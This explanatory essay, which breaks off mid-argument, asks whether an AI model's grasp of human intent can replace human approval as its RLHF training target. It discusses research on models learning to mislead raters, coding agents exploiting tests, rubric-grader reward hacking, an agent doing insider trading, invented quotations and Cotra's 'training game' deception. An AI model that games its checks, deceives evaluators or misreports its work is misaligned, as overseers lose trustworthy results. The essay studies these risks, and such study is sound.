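# Whether an AI model's knowledge of what people intend can replace human approval as its training target

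## Approval, correctness and intent in the training of language models

Companies that build AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude train them largely on human approval. People judge samples of the assistant's answers, a second model learns to imitate those judgments, and training makes the assistant more likely to give answers that the second model rates highly. The human judges make mistakes, and a capable model may know better than they do what the user wanted. Researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to get AI systems to do what people intend, disagree about whether that knowledge can replace approval as the training target. Much of the disagreement is about how the training works.

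### From predicting text to answering people

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Training begins with a vast collection of text, mostly from the web. At each position in the text, the model predicts the next token, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual next token more probable. The result, called a base model, has learned a good deal about what people want, because the text is full of requests, complaints and corrections, but it has not been trained to be useful to anyone.

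In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) had a large base model, Llama 3.1 405B, continue the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It produced the name George W. Bush, followed by text about a governor, an executive order and the 2009 calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, answered in two sentences and stopped. Both models had learned the fact, but only Tülu 3 responded as if it had been asked a question.

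The classic method for that further training is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used it at OpenAI to build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote good answers to some 13,000 prompts. The base model learned to imitate these answers. The contractors then ranked between four and nine model-written answers to each of 33,000 prompts.

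From these rankings the team trained a reward model, a language model altered so that it outputs a single number, the score r, for a prompt and an answer. The scores have a fixed relation to the raters' choices:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

If A scores one point above B, the formula predicts that a rater will prefer A 73 percent of the time; a two-point lead raises this to 88 percent. Training adjusts the reward model so that its predictions fit the rankings as closely as possible. Ouyang and colleagues found that their reward models still predicted only about 72 percent of the contractors' preferences, while the contractors agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time.

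In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the assistant writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and each score drives an update of the parameters. Lambert reduces the update to one line:

change in parameters ∝ Ψ × ∇ log π(answer | prompt)

Here π(answer | prompt) is the probability that the model gives to the answer it just wrote, and ∇ log π is the direction to move the parameters to make that answer more probable. Ψ measures how good the answer was, for instance its score minus the average score of other answers to the same prompt. The update makes the model a little more likely to write that answer again if Ψ is positive, and a little less likely if Ψ is negative. Developers usually also add a penalty that grows as the model drifts from its starting point, so it keeps most of what it had already learned.

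In the usual form of RLHF, the score covers the whole answer, with no indication from the rater or the reward model of which feature earned the approval. An update strengthens whatever in the model produced the approved answer.

### A reviewer who misses a bug

Suppose someone asks an assistant for a Python function that opens the file at a given path but refuses any file outside a directory called /safedir. The assistant writes code that checks whether the full path starts with "/safedir". A reviewer tries one file inside the directory, which the function opens, and one elsewhere on the disk, which it refuses, and then rates the answer highly. But the function will also open files in a neighbouring directory named /safedir_old, because their paths start with "/safedir" too. The reviewer is hypothetical, but *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) shows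 ChatGPT making this mistake on the same task.

Approval is a high rating from the reviewer, or a high score from a reward model trained on such ratings. Correctness is whether the function blocks access to outside files, whatever the reviewer believes. This function does not, because it allows access through /safedir_old. Intent is what the person asking would want from the code if they fully understood it, which here includes closing that gap.

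An output is thus correct only if it meets the intent. It can satisfy a written version of the intent and still be wrong. For example, a function that opened all permitted files for writing, erasing their contents, would obey every word of the request. Programmers encountered this gap long ago. Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* describes an old Lisp machine with a command called DWIM, "Do What I Mean", which users typed after an error to have the machine guess what they had been trying to do.

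Approval often tracks correctness well enough. For example, reviewers rightly mark down code that crashes on the first try. InstructGPT improved both in ways its raters could see and in ways that mattered independently of them. On tasks where the answer should draw only on a supplied text, Ouyang and colleagues found invented facts in 21 percent of its answers, compared with 41 percent for the older GPT-3.

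Approval and correctness can differ when a reviewer misses a bug, or marks down sound code because it uses an unfamiliar library function. A reviewer may also judge accurately but by the wrong standard. Ouyang and colleagues told their contractors to infer what the user wanted, but conceded that a contractor who had only the prompt might infer something else. They also changed their instructions. Contractors put helpfulness first during training, but in the final evaluation they put truthfulness and harmlessness first, the priorities the team said it really cared about. Some requests have no correct answer. Lambert sets two short poems about an optimistic goldfish side by side and asks which is better. The rater's taste can differ from that of the person who made the request, but an answer key would not help.

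Human raters miss errors often enough to matter. McAleese and colleagues asked contractors to review code in which other people had planted subtle bugs. The contractors came from the pool that rated ChatGPT's answers, had a median of five years' experience with Python, and spent around fifty minutes on each review, but they caught far fewer of the bugs than AI critics did. The team also ran a critic over ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called flawless. When the critic flagged a possible problem, a human reviewed the answer again using the critique, and in 24 percent of those cases found a fault that substantially lowered the rating. This figure covers only the answers the critic flagged, so it is not the error rate of the whole dataset.

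Such a miss carries directly into the update. Suppose the assistant writes two versions of the file function, a short one with the hole and a longer, sound one, and a reward model trained on hurried reviewers scores them 3 and 2. If Ψ is each answer's score minus the other's, it is +1 for the flawed code and −1 for the sound code, so the update makes the hole more likely. One such update does little harm, but over many updates, errors that follow a pattern don't cancel out as random ones largely would.

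Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how far approval can rise without correctness. They lacked enough human ratings of programs to train a reward model for programming problems. Because they had noticed that human reviewers mostly wrote two or three simple tests, they rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests of each problem. Students with Python experience then had ten minutes to judge each program. After training, the share of programs they accepted rose by 14.3 percentage points, while the share that passed the full set of tests barely changed. Among wrong programs, the share they accepted rose from 29.6 to 47.9 percent. Models trained on the full measure of correctness did become more correct, and misled people far less often when wrong, which suggests that the reward signal caused the problem, not reinforcement learning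 itself. The programming model had about seven billion parameters, small by present standards, and the experiment did not measure how well it understood what the problems called for. It therefore leaves open whether a model that understood intent more fully would have learned something better from the same flawed reward.

### Automatic tests and AI graders

Human ratings are no longer the only source of reward in training. In mathematics and programming, developers now often reward answers that match a known solution or pass automatic tests. For open-ended work, they also use rubrics, which are lists of criteria that an AI grader checks one by one. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes both methods and notes that rubrics make the reward depend heavily on the quality of the grader.

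Scoring code with tests removes the effect of the reviewer's false beliefs but relies on a written version of the intent. If a test suite tries a system file but never a file in /safedir_old, the flawed function gets a perfect score. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) cites work by Zhong and colleagues in which coding agents often exploited the tests when given tasks that were impossible to do honestly.

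AI graders also make errors that a model can exploit. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested two graders, the stronger of which agreed with a reference panel on 92 percent of judgments before training began. During training, this grader gave the model's answers credit for criteria they had not met before, and the panel rejected 15 to 21 percent of that new credit on medical questions and 19 to 28 percent on scientific ones. The rejected share did not grow as training went on, so the stronger grader limited the problem but did not eliminate it.

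### What the model knows, what it does and what trains it

People often conflate three questions when they argue about intent. The first is whether the model knows the intent, for example whether it recognises the flaw when someone asks if the file function keeps out /safedir_old. The second is whether its behaviour follows the intent, so that it writes the sound version even when nobody has mentioned the flaw. The third, which concerns the training process more than the model, is whether anything in the training signal depends on whether the flaw is present.

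The answers can occur in almost any combination. A model might behave well by copying a secure pattern from its training text without understanding the pattern's purpose. An expert reviewer or a thorough set of tests can make the training signal reflect the intent even if the model does not yet know it. The most important case here is one where the model knows what is intended but the reviewer does not, and the training signal follows the reviewer.

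That case is realistic. McAleese and colleagues tested AI critics that included ordinary ChatGPT, which was prompted for a critique but had no special training in finding bugs. Like the specially trained critics, it caught many more of the inserted bugs than the human reviewers did. So the kind of model that makes such errors can also be able to detect them. But its judgment is unreliable. The AI critics also reported imaginary bugs and trivial complaints much more often than people did, so a training process that accepted every complaint would penalize sound code.

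### Three senses of "replace"

In the most modest sense, approval remains the training signal, and the model's knowledge of intent affects only what it learns from that signal. If reviewers give high ratings to a thousand file functions, the model could learn at least two things, either to write what reviewers accept or to write what the person asking wants. These lead to different code only where a reviewer would err. If the base model already has a ready concept of what people want from code, training may strengthen that concept, and the assistant would then fix a hole in the code that the reviewer would never have noticed. Those who argue that a model which understands intent will come to follow it hope for this outcome.

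Training on approval can teach a model more than the rated examples contain. InstructGPT's training prompts were over 96 percent English. In *Aligning Massive Models*, a talk on human feedback and its limits, Steinhardt (2023) shows a request in French for a short story about a frog. The base model responded with more story prompts, as if continuing a book of exercises, while InstructGPT began to write the story. Some general notion of doing what the user asks had evidently carried over to French. But a French-speaking reviewer would also have approved of the story, so the example cannot show whether the model learned to do what users ask or to do what reviewers approve of. Steinhardt warns that this training in effect rewards the model for convincing the rater that it is doing a good job, which it can do without doing one.

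A more radical proposal uses the model's own knowledge as the training signal. Developers would ask the model whether the function lets outside files through and train on its answer instead of the reviewer's rating. Supporters of unsupervised elicitation and self-reward defend versions of this proposal. Unsupervised elicitation trains a model on labels it generated itself so that it applies a concept it already has. Self-reward uses the model's own verdicts to score its outputs during reinforcement learning. The argument for the proposal is stronger where the model judges better than the available raters, but the proposal also removes the outside check on the model's verdicts.

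Correction, which lies between the two, keeps the reviewer's rating but treats it as evidence of what the reviewer wanted, given what the reviewer believed. Our reviewer approved the function while believing that it blocked access to everything outside /safedir. The approval therefore supports code that actually does this, and the training process should reward the sound version and withhold credit from the flawed one. Researchers who try to infer people's aims from mistaken feedback defend this sense. It preserves information that only the reviewer may have, such as the fact that the boundary matters at all. However, it requires a belief model, which is a description of what the reviewer thinks happened, and that description can be wrong. If the reviewer knew about /safedir_old and was content to leave it readable, but the belief model assumed otherwise, the training process would wrongly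 overrule the reviewer.

The position that training reinforces whatever raters approve directly contradicts only the first hope. On that view, the missed bugs are part of the training data, and each one reinforces writing code that gets past the reviewer, whatever the model understands about the request. Someone who holds this position can still favour changing or correcting the signal, and has a stronger reason to do so than someone who expects good generalization to make up for the errors.

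## The case that a model which understands intent will come to follow it

The hope that a machine which understands its makers' intent will also follow it is older than today's language models. In 2012 the psychologist Gary Marcus wrote in the New Yorker about a computer, programmed to maximize human pleasure, that might put everyone on an intravenous dopamine drip. Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, called such stories incoherent. Loosemore argued that a machine clever enough to overpower humanity would know its own reasoning can fail, because its abstract concepts are imprecise, its probabilities contain errors and it has to cut its searches short. If its programmers told it that they hadn't meant the drip, it would have good reason to treat the plan as one of those failures. In Loosemore's view, the stories only work if the machine disregards the programmers'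 objection.

Loosemore concluded that such a machine would notice the contradiction in its design and modify itself to be safe. *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a later version of the essay, softened this to "(probably) safer". The conclusion also depended on the kind of machine. Loosemore contrasted AIs that reason from explicit goal statements with what he called swarm relaxation systems, in which many simple elements adjust to one another until they roughly satisfy a mass of weak constraints. He gave the world's seven billion human minds as working examples. He expected such a system's goals to be as sensitive to context as its thinking.

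Language models are closer to a swarm than to a logic engine, but it is an assumption that their goals are as flexible as their thinking. A machine can agree that its programmers meant something else, and even that they built it wrongly, and still choose the plan that best achieves its existing goal. Knowing that it makes mistakes gives it a reason to recheck how it pursues that goal, but no reason to replace the goal with the one they intended unless it already cares what they meant.

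More recent optimists mostly argue that ordinary training has a fair chance of producing this care, not that it follows from intelligence. People often call this "alignment by default", though the phrase covers other claims too; *senses of alignment by default* lists, for instance, the view that commercial incentives will stop companies from deploying dangerously misaligned systems. Here the phrase refers only to the claim about training.

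### Concepts that exist before the feedback

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith starts from the order in which a model learns things. He wrote *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), shortly before joining the AI company Anthropic, as a reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training will leave AIs with a mix of alien drives that happened to earn high scores. They often compare training to natural selection, which favoured people who passed on their genes but produced people who want many other things.

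Carlsmith replies that natural selection could only instill cruder drives, rather than a desire for genetic success as such, because until recently nobody had the concept of genetic success. A language model, by contrast, has already learned what helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty mean from a vast amount of human text before a rater first scores its answers. Approval training can therefore build on those concepts.

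The argument depends on two premises: that predicting human text gives a model human concepts early, and that training tends to build motives out of concepts the model already has. The first is now hard to dispute. The second is a claim about likelihood. Carlsmith grants that a model can know what honesty is without being motivated by it, and says only that early understanding makes it "more likely" that such concepts end up structuring the model's motives.

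If he is right, behaviour that raters reinforced in one setting should carry over to settings no rater covered, and in ways that people find natural. Carlsmith thinks this has already happened. Quite basic RLHF-type methods have produced good behaviour that generalizes fairly well, though not perfectly, to unfamiliar inputs. He finds this hard to reconcile with the idea that AI thinking is thoroughly alien. Researchers who look inside networks also often find representations that people can interpret, though he warns that they are more likely to notice and report the ones they recognise. He also complains that pessimists count each bizarre failure as evidence but ignore the many times nothing bizarre happened.

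Carlsmith still finds it quite plausible that the motives of current models are strange, and that those of their successors will be too. He is reassured largely because he asks only that AIs follow instructions and reject opportunities to seize power. He thinks they could do that even with somewhat alien motives, much as an image classifier can be reliable enough to use although it makes errors no person would make. That part of his case has little bearing on the question of approval and intent, because an assistant could turn down every chance to seize power and still write the file function that leaves /safedir_old open.

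A base model also learns what gets past a judge just as early as it learns what people want, because its training text includes code reviews, exam tips and advice to salespeople. It has both concepts before training on human ratings begins, so the order of learning leaves open which one it will follow.

### How a rough label could pick out the right concept

An argument from 2020 gives one reason why training might settle on what people want. It starts from the difference between predicting something and having a usable concept of it. A simulation of every molecule in a group of people would predict everything they do, so it must contain their values somewhere, but nobody could point to the part that represents them. On this view, pointing to values is harder than learning them. Similarly, a molecular model of a forest would contain every tree but have no separate entry for "tree". Yet neural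 networks trained to predict often do have such an entry. Researchers have found networks of various designs in which the activity of one neuron, or a simple combination of a few, corresponds to trees.

The proposed explanation is that "tree" is a natural abstraction, a summary that keeps only the information about a thing that is relevant at a distance. The exact position of a molecule in the trunk makes no difference across the street, because the random motion of the air drowns out its effect. A network can't keep track of every molecule, so it has to rely on such summaries to predict well. What people value may be another natural abstraction, a property of people roughly as a branching pattern is a property of trees. A quick test of a natural abstraction is whether people can grasp the idea from a few examples without a definition. They can usually grasp what somebody wants this way,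 but they usually get evolutionary fitness wrong, which fits Carlsmith's contrast with natural selection.

Any set of approval ratings is a proxy for what people want, and a learner with enough clean ratings would learn the proxy, errors included. But if the ratings are so noisy that they fit both the raters' habits and people's real wishes, a learner that starts from a base model can easily score well by using the concept it already has of what people want. The ratings then direct the model to that concept, which is a better target than the one they describe. In the file example, "code that does what the person needs" explains nearly all of the reviewer's verdicts, even though the reviewer missed the hole.

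This requires the ratings to be good enough to lead the model to the concept, but too noisy to reveal the raters' own habits. A small calculation shows how narrow that window can be. It treats training as weighing two hypotheses, which real training does not literally do, so the numbers are only illustrative. Let the model begin by favouring "raters reward what people want" over "raters reward what looks right to them" by 1,000 to 1. Most ratings fit both hypotheses equally well and change nothing. The exceptions are disputed cases like the file function, where the hypotheses predict different verdicts. If raters follow their own habits in such cases with probability p, and each hypothesis allows for that amount of noise, an average disputed case moves the logarithm of the odds towards the raters' habits by

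(2p − 1) × ln(p / (1 − p))

If p is 0.75, about 13 disputed cases erase the head start. If p is 0.55, so that raters are barely more consistent than a coin toss, it takes about 340. InstructGPT's training used 33,000 ranked prompts, so if one in a hundred had been a disputed case, there would have been 330. Noisier ratings therefore preserve the better concept's head start for longer, while more ratings with the same regular mistakes reduce it. This implies that a model might follow intent early in approval training and stop doing so later, which could be tested.

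The researcher who set out the argument gave it about a 10 percent chance of working in the short term and perhaps half that in the long term, and cautioned that the window might not exist at all. These figures rest on a 70 percent chance that networks trained for prediction would contain a simple representation of human values, and then a 10 to 20 percent chance that training on ratings would make that representation the network's goal. The approach still seemed worth attention because, while an AI that had learned to look good would design successors that were better at it, one that really pursued what people want could help design its successors without passing on a distorted goal.

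This researcher most expected the plan to fail through deception, which can happen without any intent to deceive. Developers try out training objectives and keep the models that seem to do what they want, so they select for models that seem to do it, whether or not they actually do. Like the reviewer who missed the bug, the developers would not see the problem, and nothing in the plan would alert them to it.

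Critics argued that a system that predicts people well will have a concept of what they say they value as well as of what they actually value. It will probably have several concepts of stated values, one for each group whose talk it has read. These fit the ratings better than the true values do, and the more of them there are, the more likely the model is to learn to pursue one of them instead. Another objection is that a model can have a concept without adopting it as an aim. A model with some other aim could use an accurate understanding of what its trainers want simply to please them.

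The pointer argument applies to any task whose unstated requirements the base model already grasps. It is stronger when the target is the intent behind a request for a file function, which is far simpler than human values as a whole. But the raters' habits are also simpler to learn for that task. For example, a reviewer who tries one file inside the directory and one outside it is easy to predict.

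### What a reward strengthens

In Lambert's formula for the reinforcement learning update, the score is only a multiplier, and nothing in the formula gives the model the aim of scoring well. This supports an objection to the pointer argument's assumption that training is a search for whatever best fits the ratings.

Suppose a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever was active in the robot's network at the time, which is probably something that recognises rubbish and reaches for it. The presses have never strengthened an interest in the button, so when the robot later learns that the button exists, it has no particular motive to press it. Training does select for whatever earns reward, but it selects just as strongly for everything that reliably accompanies reward. If a robot earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the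 only red object in the room, then training favours reaching the goal, reaching red objects and earning reward equally.

The same reasoning applies to honest reporting, which means answering with what the model takes to be true. A common objection is that training for it is circular, because the trainer must already be able to tell which answers are honest in order to reward them. Defenders of the shaping view reply that the trainer does not need to be a perfect judge. If raters try to reward true answers and usually succeed, and the model drew those answers from its own picture of the world, each reward strengthens the path from that picture to the answer. An occasional mistaken reward need not undo this.

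They also point to how common algorithms compute an update. PPO, a reinforcement learning method that developers often use in RLHF, asks how much better a step turned out than expected:

A = R + γV(next state) − V(current state)

R is the reward at that step, V is a learned estimate of the reward still to come, and γ is a factor that can make later rewards count for less. When rewards are rare, R is zero at most steps, and the size of the update depends on how the estimate has changed. So flaws in the reward don't translate directly into flaws in the model, and anyone who predicts one from the other has to explain how V carries the flaw over. This is a fair point, but it offers limited protection, because V learns from the same rewards. If reviewers regularly approve code with a certain kind of hole, V will come to expect a high score for it.

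On the shaping view, the result of training depends heavily on what the model was already doing when it was rewarded. A sound starting model and early examples that call for honest work would matter more than removing the last few errors from the ratings. This fits with Carlsmith's emphasis on what comes first.

The weak point is the assumption that honest computation produced the rewarded answers. A model that worked out what the rater would believe would have given mostly the same answers, and the same rewards would have strengthened that process instead. The shaping view was at first an account of agents that learn through reinforcement alone, and in 2022 its advocate saw no reason why such an agent would think about reward at all when it started learning. In 2025 the same researcher conceded that language models, which have already learned from text, might have such thoughts from the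 start, and that RLHF may well reinforce them. The researcher had only ever claimed that honest reporting could plausibly emerge from imperfect feedback, and left open whether even perfect feedback would guarantee it.

### How current models behave

In *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, the AI safety researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso (2025) wrote that the behaviour of models so far had left him fairly convinced, and more so over time, that "intent-alignment is basically happening". He argued that models learn what is good and bad from their original training text, and that a little further training quickly pushes them towards the good. On the classic account, applying more and more reinforcement learning should have given models ever stranger goals, but they have become better at following what developers want. He added that this usually, but not always, includes what users want.

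One of Garriga-Alonso's main examples is an experiment by Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception. The group placed a ChatGPT-powered trading agent in a company under pressure, where a colleague let slip news of a coming merger. The agent bought the shares, which was illegal insider trading. Garriga-Alonso interprets this as a subordinate guessing what its managers want while leaving them able to deny it. He notes that the agent behaved this way nearly 100 percent of the time when strongly instructed to, and nearly 0 percent when strongly instructed not to. The agent did respond to instructions, but one that sought only its managers' approval would have done the same, so the experiment doesn't distinguish following intent from seeking approval.

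He also cites Cundy and Gleave (2025), who trained lie detectors on a model's internal activity and rewarded the model according to the detectors' readings. Lies fell from 25 to 5 percent. The detectors added information that no rater's approval contained, so the result supports changing the training signal more than it supports relying on approval to generalize well. He called his evidence on jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules, "basically a wash", since larger models were not consistently harder to jailbreak.

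Some of the sharpest objections came from daily users of the models. One critic had asked ChatGPT for quotations from a scanned PDF. By the critic's account, it returned invented quotations, then invented more when asked for real ones. This troubled the critic because the inventions looked just like something that would earn a high rating if genuine. Another reader saw no need to suspect deceit, since a model that invents a weather report will naturally produce something that resembles one. Garriga-Alonso tried the same file. A free version of ChatGPT reported that it couldn't read the file. The paid version gave one short, genuine quotation that it had not got from the file, and reported the difficulty only when he asked for more. He attributed the problem to unreliability, but conceded that such inventions might be hard to remove and called the example "a bit of an update".

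Whether or not this counts as lying, it matters for comparing approval with intent, because the user plainly wanted quotations from the file, yet anyone who didn't check would have been pleased with the output. A few conversations can't show how common this is, but other critics described coding agents that exploited tests despite explicit instructions not to, so the problem was not confined to PDFs.

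Another worry was that a model might follow its own, slightly different idea of what people want, which would look like success in ordinary use. Garriga-Alonso agreed that putting today's models' understanding of human values into a superintelligence unchanged would be fatal. He expects each generation of models to help train the next and to try to improve its moral sense along the way. A critic asked why a system with slightly wrong values would want anyone to correct them. The critic suggested that it might accept correction if training had made it willing to, but that having roughly good values would not be enough. Garriga-Alonso accepted the distinction. He also admitted that his step-by-step argument, in which each aligned model aligns its successor, is not valid as it stands, because small errors might grow along the chain.

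How much more capable each new model is than the one supervising it matters for that chain, and the size of the gap depends on how capability is measured. The length of the tasks that models can complete has grown exponentially, which suggests that the gaps are widening, but scores on indices that combine many benchmarks have risen roughly linearly.

Some researchers who reject his conclusion accept much of what he observed. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that most current language models are "pretty well aligned". The researcher David Dalrymple says in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* that they are more aligned than he had expected, though his estimate of existential risk from AI still starts at 5 percent. Jan Leike, also at Anthropic, tells Transformer that the field is still doing alignment "on easy mode",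 because the models aren't really superhuman yet. As long as people can catch most of a model's mistakes, a model that follows intent will mostly behave like one that seeks approval, so good behaviour today is weak evidence about which kind of model training has produced.

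## The case that training reinforces what raters approve

Critics answered Loosemore by distinguishing between knowing what people want and caring about it. A chess player who works out what an opponent hopes for doesn't start hoping for it too. Similarly, a machine with some other goal could understand its makers' wishes completely and use that understanding only to predict their reactions.

The critics also argued that developers can't leave the problem to the machine by telling it to adopt the right goals once it is smart enough to work them out. Developers have to build that instruction into an early system that isn't yet smart, using their own imperfect idea of what the right goals are. The later system will act on what they built, even if it understands perfectly that they should have built something else.

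These critics mostly had in mind machines whose programmers write the goal in code. Nobody does that with a language model, so the distinction proves less in that case. It shows that knowing the intent is not enough, as Carlsmith grants, but training could still turn that knowledge into a motive. Showing that it won't requires a further argument about what ratings reinforce, which starts from the kind of mistakes raters make.

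### Mistakes that follow a pattern

Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made the argument briefly in *AGI Ruin* (2022), his list of reasons to expect powerful AI to kill everyone. Human raters, he wrote, make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". The best explanation of their ratings therefore includes those errors, and a learner that reproduces the ratings faithfully will reproduce the errors too. Yudkowsky stresses that the problem lies in the ratings, not the learning algorithm, so a better algorithm would not help.

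Suppose a model labels 100 code samples as acceptable or not, and earns a point whenever its label matches the rater's. The rater is wrong about ten of them. The model could follow intent, labelling each sample by whether the code does what the person asking wanted. Or it could use rater simulation, giving whichever label the rater would judge correct.

In the first case, the rater's errors follow a pattern. Ten of the samples check a path by its opening characters, as the /safedir function did, and the rater approves all ten. A model that simulates the rater matches the rater's verdict on every sample and earns 100 points, while a model that follows intent correctly rejects the ten faulty samples and earns only 90.

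Now suppose the rater's ten errors fall at random. The model can't predict where they fall, so its best guess about the rater's verdict on any sample is the correct label. The two strategies then produce the same labels, and both have an expected score of 90 points. Copying the rater's error rate would lower the score. If the model reversed ten of its labels at random, it would on average reproduce only one of the rater's errors and match the rater on 82 samples.

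If the rater makes no errors, both strategies earn 100 points, and the reward gives training no basis for choosing between them.

Real raters err less consistently than the one in the first case. Suppose the rater approves each of the ten faulty samples with 70 percent probability and judges the other 90 correctly. Predicting approval for all ten then scores 97 points on average, and following intent scores 93. At 50 percent, both average 95. Below 50 percent, rejection is both the right answer and the best prediction of the rater's verdict, so the two strategies again give the same answers. Simulating the rater therefore scores higher than following intent only where the rater usually gets some recognisable kind of case wrong.

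A more capable model will recognise more kinds of case. It may be able to predict reviewers' errors that a weaker model can't, because it has learned which reviewers skip long files or which libraries they distrust. On this argument, a model that understands more can gain more by simulating the rater, which is the opposite of what Loosemore hoped.

People draw conclusions of different strengths from this. The weakest is that a model learns some of its raters' mistakes. A stronger one is that it learns to predict approval in general, and will therefore exploit kinds of mistakes that never came up in training. The strongest is that approval becomes the model's goal, and it will pursue that goal by whatever means it has.

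The ten lost points directly support only the cautious conclusion. A model could learn to accept prefix checks by learning that such code is fine, without representing the reviewer. Wen and colleagues found that training on the easiest tests produced wrong programs that people accepted more often, which also fits this conclusion without requiring either of the others.

### From learned mistakes to predicting approval

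In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*, Ajeya Cotra (2022) imagined a company, Magma, that trains a model called Alex to predict text and video, then to imitate people working at computers, and finally to earn reward on a wide range of tasks, largely from human feedback. She argued that an AI takeover is more likely than not if companies race ahead, this method is enough to produce AI that transforms science, and developers take only basic precautions. She adopted these assumptions to see where they led, and did not claim that all of them would hold.

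When Alex knows its evaluators are wrong about something, an honest answer will predictably get less reward than the answer they believe. If the Catholic Church had trained Alex in the 1400s, Alex would have received more reward by hiding any discovery that the earth moves around the sun. Cotra thinks it would be very surprising if modern engineers had no comparable errors. Alex could also increase its reward in less blatant ways, such as focusing on the parts of a task that evaluators notice or appearing more thoughtful than it is.

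Cotra argues that the obvious remedies change which behaviour earns the most reward but still leave some cases where deception earns more than honesty. If Magma hires more careful evaluators, Alex gains by learning what careful people overlook. If Magma sets traps and penalises the lies it catches, Alex gains by working out when it is probably in a trap. Consistent honesty can at best match the reward from deceiving people when it helps, and it does so only if training contains no situation in which Alex could see that deception would earn more. If there are even a few such situations, the best overall policy is to watch for them, which Cotra calls "playing the training game".

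This goes well beyond learning that prefix checks are fine, because a model looking for its evaluators' mistakes will find new ones. Cotra's argument also assumes that training finds the policy with the highest score. Her defence is that it would be dangerous to bet on deep learning being powerful enough to produce a model like Alex, yet weak enough to settle on honesty when an obvious alternative predictably scores higher. That is a reasonable worry about where heavy training leads, but it is little help in predicting how far a given amount of training will move a model that already has a concept of what people want.

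Simon Skade gives a more mechanical account in *What Values May an AI Learn?*, an introduction to the alignment problem from around the start of 2026. His imaginary chatbot has three parts. An actor proposes a reply, a world model predicts how the user will respond, and a critic estimates how much reward the reply will earn. The chatbot sends the reply if the estimate is high; otherwise, the actor looks for a better one. The critic can read the world model's internal activity, and training adjusts the critic until its estimates match the rewards users give.

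Early on, the critic might only check whether the world model predicts that the user will say something like "amazing". Later it might learn to value honesty. Users penalise statements they can tell are false, so the world model probably already compares each reply with its representation of the facts, and the critic could lower its reward estimate whenever the two differ. But the world model also represents what the user believes. Comparing the reply with those beliefs is about as simple, and it predicts the reward better. When a user doesn't notice a falsehood, the honesty check predicts a low reward but the user gives a high one, so training weakens the check. Training also weakens it when a user marks down a true statement. The critic therefore ends up favouring replies that users will think are true.

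Skade expects the same difficulty with other good qualities. Working out what a person intends seems harder than estimating whether they will like the text in front of them, and the second estimate predicts reward better.

He also says that current language models don't work like this. His critic starts from nothing, while a language model starts from human text and patterns of reasoning, which he thinks probably explains much of why today's models are mostly nice. More reinforcement learning may make that starting point matter less. Another difference is that the critic chooses the replies in Skade's chatbot, so whatever it learns to predict becomes what the system pursues. In the PPO method described earlier, the learned estimate V only affects the size of the updates, and the finished assistant runs without it. Skade designed his chatbot to act on predicted approval, and whether a trained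 assistant would do so is an open question.

One commenter on Skade's essay argued that natural abstractions arise from structure in the world, so they should shape the world model much more than the critic, which learns from a single number at a time. Another replied that these numbers can convey a lot over a whole course of training if a capable judge assigns them. But even if the critic uses the world model's human concepts, it can use the concept of what a user believes as easily as the concept of truth.

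Skade mentions two possible ways to make the critic focus less on reward itself. Developers could try to keep the AI from learning about reward or the people who give it, though a model trained on web text will have read about both. Or they could instil good values early and stop training the critic before it learns to value reward directly. Stopping early relies on the same narrow window as the pointer argument.

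### From predicting approval to wanting it

A model can predict approval well without having approval as a goal, just as a journalist can write in a newspaper's house style out of habit, without thinking about what the editor will say. The difference would show if the model found a way to raise its ratings without producing output that people like, for instance by altering the record of ratings or pressuring the reviewer. Only a model whose goal was approval, or something approval would bring, would have a reason to do so.

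Yudkowsky wrote that an AI that perfectly learned and maximized the rewards human operators assign would kill those operators, because deceiving or replacing them is also a way to get high ratings. But elsewhere in the same MIRI list, he argues that training hard on an exact objective does not produce a system that pursues that objective in new circumstances. His evidence is the comparison with natural selection that Carlsmith disputes. Although Yudkowsky expects training to miss its target, his point about ratings is that they would be the wrong target even if an AI learned to pursue them exactly.

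Cotra also finds it "very plausible" that Alex would not be trying to maximize reward once Magma released it into the world. It might have a mix of other motives, and she considers whether a sincere wish to help people could be one of them. That wish would have raised Alex's reward early in training, when it understood little about its situation, but so would many other drives, such as a drive to finish tasks quickly. Once Alex understood how training worked, a helpful motive could survive only if it led Alex to play the training game as ruthlessly as any other motive would. Cotra's argument therefore gives much stronger support to the prediction that Alex would seek approval during training than to the claim that it would desire approval. She thinks the danger remains even without that desire.

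The shaping view also gives no reason to expect a desire for approval unless thoughts about approval were already helping to produce the answers.

### Whether a few errors change the whole policy

In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* (2023), a written dialogue between two alignment researchers, Eli Tyre asked John Wentworth why we wouldn't just lose some value in the places where a reward model is wrong. If so, in the case of the code samples, a model trained by the mistaken rater would accept prefix checks and otherwise do what people want.

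Wentworth replied that small errors are harmless if they are small everywhere, but that in many situations human ratings are "predictably spectacularly far off" from what people want. He gave the example of a trip to a theme park, where queues take up 95 percent of the time but only about 30 percent of his memory of the day. An AI that arranged outings to earn good ratings afterwards would have little reason to shorten the queues.

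One commenter objected that optimizing an imperfect score can still work. Write the rating of an outcome as

U = V + X

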